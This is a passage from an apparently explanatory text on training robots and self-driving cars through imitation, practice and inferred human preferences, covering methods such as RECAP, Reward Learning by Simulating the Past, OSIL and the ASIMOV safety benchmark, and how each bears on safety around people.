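The first term is the expected reward when the policy drives. The second is the logarithmic loss with its sign reversed, which is higher when the policy gives a higher probability to the action a that the human driver took in situation s. The number λ sets the balance between them. The policy learns from both terms in situations that the recordings cover, and mainly from the reward in other situations.

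The reward could be simple because the car learned ordinary driving by imitation. It was zero unless the car came within one metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. At 40 centimetres from another vehicle it was −0.6, and at contact it was −1. This taught the car to keep its distance, but the reward reflected very little of how people judge accidents. A collision was only five times as bad as passing at 80 centimetres, and a light scrape was as bad as a fatal crash.

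To find difficult situations, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on about 86,000 examples labelled by people. It predicted whether one of Waymo's existing planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove a recorded segment again in simulation. They counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road during a segment. On the hardest segments, the combined method had over 38 percent fewer failures than imitation alone. Imitation did well on easy segments, which the recordings covered thoroughly, but got much worse as difficulty rose. When trained only on the hardest 1 percent of segments, imitation also did much worse because it had too few examples to copy, while the combined method still performed well.

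Reinforcement learning without imitation was no better. The combined method improved on it by 40 percent, and the car trained on rewards alone swerved and accelerated abruptly. With the combined method, the car learned from the recordings how people drive, which the reward didn't cover, and practiced in simulation, where it could make mistakes that weren't in the recordings.

The car practised in simulation, so nobody was at risk while it learned, but differences between the simulation and the street could still make it unsafe. Standard equations described the car's motion, so the policy could learn the effects of its own steering. The other road users repeated what they had done in the recordings. If the simulated car pulled out in front of another driver, that driver did not brake or swerve in response, and a pedestrian who had waited for the original car would wait again even if the simulated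 one stopped. The policy could therefore practise avoiding people's recorded movements, but it could not learn how they would respond to what it did. To limit this error, Lu and colleagues kept the segments short and the driving close to the recordings.

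## Robots trained on demonstrations and then on their own practice

A robot arm can practise with real objects, which respond to its actions, unlike the recorded pedestrians in Waymo's simulation. If the gripper lets go of a shirt too early, the shirt slides off the table, and the robot has a record of its mistake. Several groups now train robots first on demonstrations and then on the robots' own attempts. Their results give some idea of how much practice adds to recorded data and of its drawbacks.

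### Imitation with a pretrained model

Most of these robots run a vision-language-action model, a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. It receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the shoes in the cabinet", and outputs movements. The pretrained part can already recognise a shoe and interpret the instruction. Engineers attach a smaller network, called the action expert, to generate the movements.

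If half of the demonstrators reach past a vase on its left and half on its right, a network trained to output the average movement would reach straight into the vase. The action expert, the part of the model that generates movements, avoids this by starting from random noise and refining it in a few steps into a movement that passes the vase on one side or the other. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind with about five billion parameters. On most of the robots, it generates one second of movement at a time, and the robot carries out 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of it before switching to a newer plan.

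This is still imitation, so errors can accumulate and the network can learn the wrong cues, as in the driving systems. Engineers at Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, ran into a version of the second problem. They trained the pretrained part of their model to also predict the movement, and the action expert did worse when it had access to that prediction. They suspected that it was copying the prediction and making too little use of the images, so they blocked its access to the prediction.

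### Recordings from hand-held grippers

Xiaomi's technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), describes a model pretrained on over 100,000 hours of recordings of people working with hand-held grippers. The recordings include the gripper's path, so engineers don't have to infer the action from the picture, as they do with ordinary video. Xiaomi Robotics' project page of the same name (2026) lists more than 1,700 scenarios in homes, businesses, factories and outdoor spaces. Software cut the recordings into equal segments, and a vision-language model described what changed in each.

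The engineers then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours of data so that it could control robots and follow ordinary instructions. Over 7,200 of these hours came from Xiaomi's own robots in real homes. The engineers removed idle segments, which they considered uninformative, but this may have removed examples of an operator waiting for someone to get out of the way.

To measure the effect of scale, the engineers pretrained models on different portions of about 20,000 hours of gripper recordings, since using all 100,000 would have taken too much computing power. The error in predicting movements from held-back recordings fell as the data grew and, to a lesser extent, as the model grew. They then gave the models the same robot training and tested them on storing shoes, packing a bag, and tidying a table and a sofa. The robot data included these tasks, but not the rooms or objects in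 the test.

| Hours of gripper recordings | Success in unseen environments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

Lower prediction error therefore led to more successful work in unfamiliar rooms, although a quarter of attempts still failed. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, each doubling of the data cut the failure rate by about 19 percent on average. If this continued, reaching 99 percent success would take roughly 15 more doublings, or several hundred million hours. Four data points are too few for a precise forecast, but the trend suggests that more recordings of the same kind would remove the last failures slowly. Larger models also help. With 20,000 hours of recordings, success rose from 61 percent for a model with 2.6 billion parameters to 79 percent for one with 10.5 billion.

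The recordings also made new tasks quicker to learn. With an average of under ten hours of demonstrations per task, the model succeeded in 75 percent of attempts at packing phones and boxes, loading laundry and refilling a printer. π0.5, the system that Orca matched, succeeded in 40 percent with the same demonstrations. New combinations of steps were harder. In a set of simulated kitchens, Xiaomi's model completed 80 percent of single skills but only 32 percent of longer tasks that it had not seen in training.

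### How RECAP learns from attempts

In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested what practice adds to training on demonstrations. Its method, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), starts with a vision-language-action model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. Engineers train the model further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot then attempts the task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong.

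A separate network, the value model, learns from all the attempts to predict how long success will take. Each time step costs the robot 1 point, and failure costs a large extra penalty. If V(t) is the predicted total from time t onwards, the advantage of what the robot did over the next N steps is

A = −N + V(t + N) − V(t)

With N = 50, this covers one second. Suppose V is −1,000 when the robot lifts a cup, meaning it should need about 1,000 more steps. If V is −900 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so that second went better than predicted. If the cup slips and V instead falls to −1,100, the advantage is −150.

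Software then marks each movement as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the data from the robot's own attempts is marked positive. Experts' corrections are always marked positive. The policy trains on all the data, including the failures, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works, the policy always receives the positive mark, which makes it produce movements like those marked positive in training.

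Let π(a | o) be the probability of movement a in all the data, given what the robot observes, and let π(a | +, o) be its probability among movements marked positive. The improved policy is proportional to

π(a | o) · [π(a | +, o) / π(a | o)]^β

Suppose the robot gripped a cup firmly in 30 percent of the recorded attempts and loosely in the rest, but firm grips make up 60 percent of the positive movements. The improved policy grips firmly 60 percent of the time with β = 1 and 84 percent of the time with β = 2. High values of β can push movements to the edge of the range the model has learned, and Amin and colleagues found that this can make the robot too aggressive. They used β = 1 by default.

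Every update in RECAP is supervised learning on a fixed dataset. RECAP differs from imitation because the robot chose many of the recorded actions itself, and the marks show which actions helped.

### What practice added

The main tasks were folding T-shirts and shorts, folding eleven kinds of clothing, making a double espresso with a commercial machine, and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for folding the eleven kinds of clothing and making espresso. The final success rate was about 90 percent or higher on everything except that clothing task. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours.

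People contributed to these gains, because the practice data for three of the four tasks included experts' corrections. No comparison gave the demonstration-only robot an equal amount of extra human effort. The T-shirt task better isolates the effect of practice, because the robot practised it without corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised its successes per hour by 50 percent, and its success rate passed 90 percent after the first round. The learning method also mattered. Two established reinforcement learning methods, given the same data, brought little, if any, improvement over the demonstration-only robot.

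In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the policy trained only on demonstrations often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. The main text attributes this to the robot's own attempts alone, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections, so the result is weaker evidence for unaided practice than the main text suggests.

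Other groups have built their own versions of RECAP. In *ViVa* (2026), a robot that folded shirts, packed boxes and handled paper rolls improved from 40 percent success with imitation to 63 percent after two rounds of practice. A different value model, built on a video generator, raised this to 80 percent. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of ten, which suggests few attempts per task. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but the result is evidence that practice helps outside the company that invented the method. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) extends the approach with a world model that predicts future states as well as their value.

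Data from one robot's practice can also be used to train another. Ai and colleagues trained their model π0.7 on attempts that π∗0.6 had made while practising, along with demonstrations and other data. Labels gave the speed and quality of each attempt and marked mistakes. When the engineers ran the trained model, they asked it for top quality and no mistakes. It matched the separate specialist models for espresso, laundry and boxes without further training on those tasks. It did significantly worse when Ai and colleagues left the robots' own attempts out of the training data.

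The Atari networks that learned from another agent's play mostly failed, but they had no demonstrations from people and no labels for the quality of each attempt. π0.7 had both, which may explain why it did better. If learning from another agent's attempts also works for dangerous mistakes, many robots could learn from one robot's accident.

### Failures, resets and human attention

The amount of practice varied by task.

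| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

If every box attempt had lasted the full ten minutes allowed, the two rounds would have taken 320 robot-hours. People also had to judge each attempt and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues acknowledged that their system depends on this work. They reported success rates but did not count the spills, dropped parts or damaged objects that practice caused.

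Taking over from a moving robot disrupts its work, and even experts do not correct it consistently. The shirt-folding robot became hard to correct as it approached the speed of the person who had trained it. This could be a safety problem, because a faster robot leaves its supervisor less time to prevent an accident.

Several choices limited the consequences of mistakes. The arms practised in a fixed position, and most of the objects were cloth or cardboard, although the espresso task involved hot liquid. The robot started from a policy that could already do the task fairly well and explored only through the randomness in that policy and experts' corrections. Amin and colleagues called this approach to exploration relatively naive, but reasonable when the starting policy already acts reasonably.

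Careful practice produces few examples of serious failure. *RePO-VLA* (2026) points out that RECAP's data contain mostly normal or nearly normal behaviour. The *RePO-VLA* experimenters therefore made objects slip or moved them out of place, then recorded the corrections. This gave them more examples of recovery, but doing the same with a heavy pan or a hot drink would mean creating a dangerous situation on purpose.

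Corrections can also limit where the robot experiments. *BEE* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent that correction would be in each direction. If people always lift the gripper by the same amount but vary in how far they move it sideways, the robot stays close to the corrected height and has more freedom to experiment sideways. The success rate averaged 91 percent across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 58 and 42 percent for two other methods with the same amount of practice. On the real tasks, people also intervened less often than with the other methods.

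### Success rates and safety

All of these results measure success, speed or how often people intervened. The definition of success for espresso comes closest to a safety measure, because it rules out critical mistakes such as spilling the coffee or dropping the metal filter holder. Running out of time also counts as a failure, and most failures in the box task were harmless timeouts.

A robot's success rate can improve while the robot becomes more dangerous, because the rate counts harmless and harmful failures alike. Suppose that before practice, a robot fails in 20 of 100 attempts, running out of time in 18 and spilling hot coffee in 2. After practice it fails in 10 of 100, running out of time in 6 and spilling coffee in 4, so it spills twice as often even though its failure rate has halved. RECAP's reward could encourage such a change because it penalises slowness at every step. A robot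 carrying tea would learn to prefer a quick route close to a child over a slower one, unless the person judging the attempt counted the close pass as a failure.

These tests are also too small to establish that serious accidents are rare. Even if the espresso robot had injured nobody in its 843 practice attempts, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk of injury was below about 1 in 280 per attempt. That figure would apply only to the people and surroundings in those attempts.

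*Beyond Imitation* (2026) lists safety, the cost of resets and the amount of practice needed as limits on reinforcement learning with real robots. *FORCE* (2026) warns of unsafe behaviour during uncontrolled exploration or in unfamiliar situations. The ethics statement of *WISE* (2026) limits the paper's claims to controlled laboratories and says the method is not aimed at safety-critical use. These cautions are reasonable, but they do not establish whether practice makes a robot safer around people.

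### When human data run out

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. One of their arguments, quoted by Crouse (2025) in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, is that knowledge from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science. They also predict, in a passage quoted by Turing Post, that experience will eventually far exceed human data in scale. In a talk covered by Physics World, Silver said that giving a machine human knowledge leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

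Human data have not run out in robotics. Xiaomi's success rate was still rising at 20,000 hours, and the company had collected five times as much. But good recordings are expensive, and each doubling of the data helps less. Silver and Sutton's argument is stronger when applied to skill, because a robot that only imitates can at best do as well as its demonstrations. RECAP's gains in speed support this. But a robot's mistakes may hurt someone, for example if it drops a pan, whereas a wrong proof or a faulty program in the fields Silver and Sutton named can be thrown away.

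Pretraining may shorten practice enough to make it safe. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that an early system, QT-Opt, learned from over 580,000 real grasps, which would have taken about 1,600 hours at ten seconds each. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), robots that started with a pretrained policy improved from 42 to 97 percent success with at most ten minutes of their own data, and nobody had to intervene during training. Pretraining probably accounts for a large part of the difference in practice time, but the tasks differ, so the comparison does not measure how much pretraining shortens practice. The 97 percent figure also comes from 29 successes in 30 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 83 percent.

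If a robot makes n practice attempts and each causes an accident with probability p, the expected number of accidents is np. Pretraining can reduce both n and p. A robot that makes 10,000 attempts with a 1 percent risk per attempt causes 100 accidents on average, while one that makes 60 attempts with a 0.1 percent risk causes 0.06. This is a good reason to pretrain a robot before it practices.

Short practice also gives the robot little chance to learn about rare dangers. If a child comes near in one of every 1,000 attempts, a robot that practises 60 times has a 94 percent chance of never encountering a child. Longer practice would bring more encounters, but each would put a child near a robot that is still learning. The robot can improve its grip on the cup through practice, but it needs to know how to behave around a child before it starts practising.

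## Inferring preferences from what people do

A robot could learn some of this from the results of what people already do, without anyone rating clips. Suppose a vase is still intact on the floor of a living room that a family has walked through for years. That is evidence that they avoid breaking it. If people who didn't care about the vase broke it on 1 percent of their walks across the room, its chance of surviving 1,000 walks would be about 0.004 percent. If people who did care broke it on 0.01 percent of walks, that chance would be about 90 percent. Finding the vase intact therefore multiplies the odds that the family cares by about 21,000 after 1,000 walks, but by only 1.01 after a single walk.

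### Reading a room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into a method called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot observes a single state of a room, s₀, after a person called Alice has been acting there for some time. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, so finding Alice's preferences means finding the weights θ. For any given weights, the method predicts her behaviour by assuming that she chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect after it. She then acts almost at random when little depends on the choice, and nearly always picks the best action when a lot does. The probability of the observed room is a sum over everything that could have happened before:

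P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀

The method searches for the weights that maximize this probability. It gives broken vases a negative weight, because if Alice didn't mind breaking them, she would probably have broken one by now.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the robot had to reach a purple door, and its instructions didn't mention a vase in the way. A robot that followed only the instructions walked over the vase, while one that also used the inferred weights went round it. In another, a toy train would stop after ten steps unless it got a new battery. One battery was missing and the train was still running, so the method inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and the robot supplied the next battery. Under two other methods, which penalised the robot for changing its surroundings, using a battery counted as a side effect, so the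 robot let the train stop.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started and treated every starting point as equally likely, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided breaking it. The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but may miss what she wants done, because it would infer that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't care much about apples.

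The programmers supplied the features and the exact dynamics of each world. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that this was unrealistic, but a robot that sees only one state needs the dynamics to work out whether people caused what it sees. The method also misses preferences that the world satisfies without human effort, such as the preference for oxygen in the air. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later placed the method in a general theory that treats the state of a room as an implicit human choice, alongside more familiar feedback such as reward and punishment.

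Listing every possible past is impractical outside very small worlds. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) extend the method to sample likely pasts instead. They use supervised learning to train one network to predict which action led to a given state, and another to predict the state before that action. Alternating between the two networks produces a simulated past. The extended method compares these pasts with what an agent would do under the current reward, and adjusts the reward until the two match.

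Lindner and Shah tried this on simulated robots called Cheetah and Hopper. From a single snapshot of a robot moving forward, both learned to move forward. The snapshot included the speeds of the joints, which made the task easier. From a snapshot of Cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method learned a rough version of the balance, though the head sometimes touched the ground. They had no score for balancing and judged the videos by eye. An older method needed 750 human comparisons to teach Cheetah to run, so learning from one snapshot takes much less human effort.

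This project tested the imitation of skills, though Lindner and Shah thought the approach was very promising for constraints such as "don't break the vase". The initial data came from random movements, which could be dangerous on a real robot, and the forward predictions came from the simulator itself. The researchers also expected their simple way of training the models would not work for real robots.

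### How bad is a collision?

Both methods are forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain people's behaviour, normally starting from recordings of it. If the reward captures why people walk round a vase, a robot can use it to avoid the vase even after somebody moves the furniture. However, many different rewards usually explain the same recordings.

Suppose a person carrying tea always takes a detour around an object they would certainly knock over on the direct path. If the detour's extra time and effort count as a penalty of 0.1, any collision penalty above 0.1 explains this choice. Recordings of the person therefore fit a collision penalty of 1, which might be right for a tower of toy bricks, as well as they fit a penalty of 1,000, which might be right for a toddler. A robot using either value will go round on most days. But if a delivery blocks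 the usual way round and the only remaining detour has a penalty of 5, the robot will go straight with a collision penalty of 1 and go round with a collision penalty of 1,000.

If going straight would cause a collision only with probability p, the detour is worthwhile for any collision penalty above 0.1/p. At a 2 percent risk, the penalty must be above 5. If people always take the detour, the recordings give no maximum for the penalty.

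In principle, people's mistakes could provide one. If a person follows the same exponential rule as Alice, and C is the penalty for a certain collision, the probability of going straight is

1 / (1 + exp(C − 0.1))

The chance of this mistake on a given trip is 29 percent for a penalty of 1, about one in 20,000 for a penalty of 10, and about one in 440 million for a penalty of 20. Counting such mistakes could not distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 1,000 in any realistic set of recordings.

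Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, ran into this problem in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge. They gave 10,000 simulated runs of an agent that followed an exponential rule to a method guaranteed to recover the true reward from unlimited data. The method found the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling, so a robot using the inferred reward would treat a catastrophe as merely undesirable.

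Their remedy was to use evidence of how careful people are. In their version of the grid, a move sometimes goes in a random direction. The agent chooses a level of carefulness c and moves as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ. Each extra level halves the chance of a slip but makes the move more expensive by a fixed amount. Suppose each level costs 1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, every slip is a fall with penalty C. The expected cost is

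c + C/2ᶜ

A person should keep adding levels of care as long as the benefit of each one outweighs its drawbacks. Someone who stops at level 3 must therefore think the penalty is between 8 and 16, and someone who stops at level 9 must think it is between 512 and 1,024. So a person's level of care lets us infer an upper limit on the penalty they have in mind, which the detour did not.

With 100 simulated runs that included carefulness, Hanslope and Aitchison recovered the severity of the fall. One of them then played the game ten times, holding down a key for longer to move more carefully. The rewards inferred from these ten games varied a lot but still showed that the fall was very bad, which is encouraging for so little data. The comparison with the 10,000 runs is imperfect because the baseline used a different inference method in a grid where moves never slipped. One of the new methods also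 capped rewards at 1,000 and favoured large gaps between the chosen action and the alternatives, which may have helped it find a large penalty.

The player also told the program exactly how careful each move was. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that future work estimate this from how fast people act. That would be harder, because a person may walk slowly past a toddler out of caution or because of a sore knee. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) argues that demonstrations by experts alone cannot show that the experts intend to avoid danger, and studies how to infer rewards from somebody who is still learning. A learner's early mistakes and later corrections could reveal what experts avoid without visible effort, but the learner has to make those mistakes first.

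### What people want and how they err

How careful people are shows what they believe is dangerous, but those beliefs can be wrong. A mother may be afraid of harmless spiders and still leave hot tea on the edge of a low table. To learn from her behaviour, the robot has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in trying to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all the person's good and bad habits of reasoning, and turns the reward into a policy π:

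p(R) = π

The robot can observe only the policy π, and for any reward, some planner would turn that reward into π. Suppose the mother always carries her tea round her toddler. She may want to keep him safe and be good at planning. Or she may want to scald him but reliably choose whatever serves that aim worst, or she may want nothing and go round him out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so the robot can never tell them apart by watching more recordings. The ambiguity about the detour is less serious, because watching her on a day when the detour carries a penalty of 5 would reduce it.

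When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning the loving mother into one who wants to scald her child only requires reversing the sign of the reward and the planner's response to it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the programs for these two explanations have nearly the same length in any reasonable programming language. The explanation by habit is also among the shortest possible. They argued, but did not prove, that a sensible account of a person is much longer because it has to describe all that person's biases in detail.

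A robot can imitate the mother without knowing what she wants, but the result matters when the robot has to avoid her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem about a robot that knows nothing about the reward. Whatever policy the robot follows, it loses, under some reward function, at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function.

One reply is that modest assumptions about human error are enough. People routinely work out what others want, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann took this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They hoped that minimal assumptions and enough data would let a machine infer the rest.

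How far this reply works depends on what the robot assumes about people. Suppose it assumes only that they usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. The robot can then rule out that the mother wants to scald her child, because going round him is the worst way to do it. It can also rule out that she wants nothing, since no behaviour would then serve her better than any other. But it can't rule out that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, including leaving her tea on the edge of the table, and a robot that accepted this explanation would leave the tea there too.

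The robot can recognise the tea as a mistake only if it has fairly accurate assumptions about particular errors. Suppose the mother passes up a detour with a penalty of 0.1 because she believes the direct route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scalding her son. Her choice implies only that the penalty for a scald is below 1,000. If the true risk is 1 in 100 and the robot assumes she knows this, it will conclude that the penalty is below 10. Her ordinary misjudgement makes the maximum a hundred times too low, and recordings of other parents won't correct it if those parents misjudge the risk in the same way.

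Researchers have tried to build such errors into their models. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from their movements in a simple grid world. A few actions often fit several combinations of these, and the program could reproduce the range of explanations that people gave for the same data. This is evidence that a program can use some of the assumptions people share, at least in simple and familiar situations, but not that those assumptions are correct.

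In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) studied how much modelling a person's beliefs can help when that person rates a machine's behaviour. They treat a rating as a weighted sum of the features that the rater believes are present. Suppose a rater gives −4 to a clip in which the robot seems to deliver the tea and startle the child. The weights for delivering the tea and startling the child must add up to −4, but they could be 1 and −5 or −3 and −1. If the rater then gives 1 to a clip in which the robot seems only to deliver the tea, the weights must be 1 and −5. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears when the linear span of the feature combinations the rater believes are in the clips includes every combination possible in the environment. Applying this result requires knowing or approximating the features and the rater's beliefs,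 and the theory covers deliberate ratings rather than everyday behaviour.

The reply therefore rules out the strangest explanations. A robot can safely assume that parents don't want to scald their children. But when the detour has a penalty of 5, the robot also needs to know how large the penalty for scalding a child is, and inferring that depends on details of what people believe and how they reason.

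### Outcomes that nobody has reacted to

Even if people were perfectly rational, recordings of their ordinary lives would leave gaps in the evidence about their preferences, because the recordings vary in only some respects. Suppose everyone in the recordings carries tea at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second. A robot might learn that early arrival is good and collisions are bad, but the recordings contain no evidence about how people would feel if it passed them at 5 metres per second. If its learned reward ignores speed, the planner will make the robot go as fast as its motors allow. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising only some variables will often set the others to extreme values.

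Soares used an old parable to illustrate a problem with superintelligent machines that learn from outcomes labelled as good or bad. The parable is about a program trained to recognise tanks hidden in woods. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day. The program did very well on pictures held back from training but badly on new ones, because it had learned to measure brightness. Testing on the held-back pictures could not reveal the mistake, since they came from the same two days.

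Soares proposed that a system should look for dimensions on which its training data give little information and ask its operators about them, but nobody knew how to make it ask the right questions first. He imagined a system that had learned to value happy-looking, human-shaped things. It might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and ask whether these things need brains only long after the programmers had lost interest. A household robot could ask about the colour of the cup before it asked about speed. It already needs a rough idea of what people care about to put its questions in a useful order.

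People also care about many outcomes they have never had a chance to react to. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a scorpion in his bedroom. He doesn't want one there, but he has never run away from one, so his behaviour has never shown this preference. Nor has people's behaviour shown their preferences about new technologies or catastrophes that have never happened. Comparing him with similar people may predict which music he will like, but it can't predict how he would feel about an outcome nobody has faced.

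His answer is to infer values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would also not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because almost everyone values health. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other things. With a single consequence x, this becomes

V(o) = r(o) + [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

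Suppose the robot leaves a kettle's cord hanging over the edge of the counter, and this raises the chance that a child gets scalded from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. If a scald is worth −500, no scald is worth 0 and the cord doesn't matter for its own sake, leaving it there changes the expected value by 0.01 × (−500) = −5. The robot can calculate this even if nobody in the recordings ever reacted to a cord.

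De Font-Reaulx proposes this but reports no experiment. The approach would greatly reduce the number of preferences the robot has to learn from recordings, because there are far fewer basic harms than ways of causing them. The robot still needs to know how much the cord raises the risk, and recordings often aren't enough to establish cause and effect. It also needs the −500, which is an input to the formula.

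### Learning from rejected behaviour

Recordings of what people reject can fill some of these gaps. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) describes a method that learns from two collections of recordings, both showing behaviour that does the task well. The behaviour in the large collection varies in how safe it is, while the behaviour in the small one seriously violates safety limits. The method doesn't require anyone to mark when something went wrong.

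OSIL first trains a network to give each moment a cost between 0 and 1. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula from the experiments with rated clips, with cost in place of reward, so that rejected recordings tend to get higher totals than the others. Some recordings in the large collection are dangerous too, but the comparison is right often enough to be useful. The method then trains a policy π to minimise

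−E[ln π(a | s)] + α E[Q]

The first term is ordinary imitation of the large collection. In the second term, Q is the policy's expected total future cost from the starting situation, and α sets its weight. This weight rises when the policy's actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks. In three of them, robots had to move as fast as possible within a speed limit, and in the other three, a small robot had to reach targets, press buttons or drive in circles while avoiding hazards or boundaries. Robots trained by plain imitation did the tasks well but often broke the safety limits. On average, OSIL's policies were safer, and the researchers report an advantage of nearly 2.8 times over the best competing method. OSIL's policies were also about as safe as those from a method that was given the true rewards and costs. This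 is good evidence that a few bad examples can make imitation safer without any exploration by the robot. But the researchers chose the 50 rejected recordings for each task from the 30 percent with the highest true cost, so no person had to recognise the danger.

The results depended on how well the bad examples covered dangerous behaviour. In one navigation task, the policies became less safe as the number of rejected recordings fell from 50 to 5, although OSIL still outperformed the other methods. In another experiment, the researchers added recordings of poor performance to the rejected collection. This left too few examples of dangerous behaviour, and none of the methods learned to act safely. Burnwal and colleagues state that the agent may not learn to avoid important kinds of bad behaviour that are missing from the data.

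OSIL doesn't reliably distinguish bad outcomes from catastrophic ones either. The cost it assigns to a moment reflects how typical that moment is of rejected recordings and can never exceed 1. If people reject recordings of both spills and scalds, the two may get almost the same cost.

Inferring preferences from behavior also requires examples of actions that people reject. Burnwal and colleagues suggest using recordings of drivers who run red lights, which happens often enough that nobody has to stage it. For a robot that carries tea, the most important examples would show people spilling it on toddlers. Nobody should stage those recordings, but anyone can write down that a robot must not spill tea on toddlers.

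## Teaching robots safety from written and labelled judgements

Ordinary text contains many judgements about what is dangerous. Safety manuals, recipes and hospital notes describe accidents that no camera recorded, and a language model that learns to predict this text also learns much of what people think about those accidents. Many robots now run on language models, so a robot's model may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of scalds before the robot ever lifts a cup.

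Engineers can also give the model explicit rules. In Google DeepMind's AutoRT system, a language model chose tasks for a fleet of robots under a "Robot Constitution", a written set of instructions to avoid tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. OODA Loop's *Google wrote a 'Robot Constitution'* (2024) reports that 53 robots took part in over 77,000 trials in seven months. These rules keep robots away from people, so they don't help a robot that has to carry tea past a child. That robot needs rules that distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour near the child, and somebody has to check that its model applies them as people would.

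### Questions from photographs and hospital records

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large collection of safety questions. Semantic safety here means the many common-sense limits on what a robot should do. For example, it should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

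Each picture question began as a harmless frame from a video of robots or people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. For example, an instruction to cut a table leg with a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table. This method produces examples of dangerous scenes that ordinary recordings lack, without putting a child next to a real robot.

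A model could often answer without using the image, because some actions, such as swinging a chainsaw around, sound dangerous almost anywhere. The researchers therefore made a smaller set by hand in which the answer depends on the image. For instance, "Place finger under this" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the object.

Other questions came from a United States system that collects injury reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. A typical note records that a 19-year-old grabbed a hot flat iron. A language model used notes like this to write situations from the injured person's point of view. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the proposed action is to forget the guard.

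The whole collection contains about 2.9 million instructions. People labelled only 1,140 of them, all in the part that the researchers used for scoring.

### Writing and revising the rules

When the vision-language model wrote instructions for an edited picture, it also wrote rules, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being, to prevent the undesirable ones. This produced thousands of overlapping rules. One method of merging them went through the list and added a rule to the constitution only if nothing there already covered it and it caused no ethical conflict.

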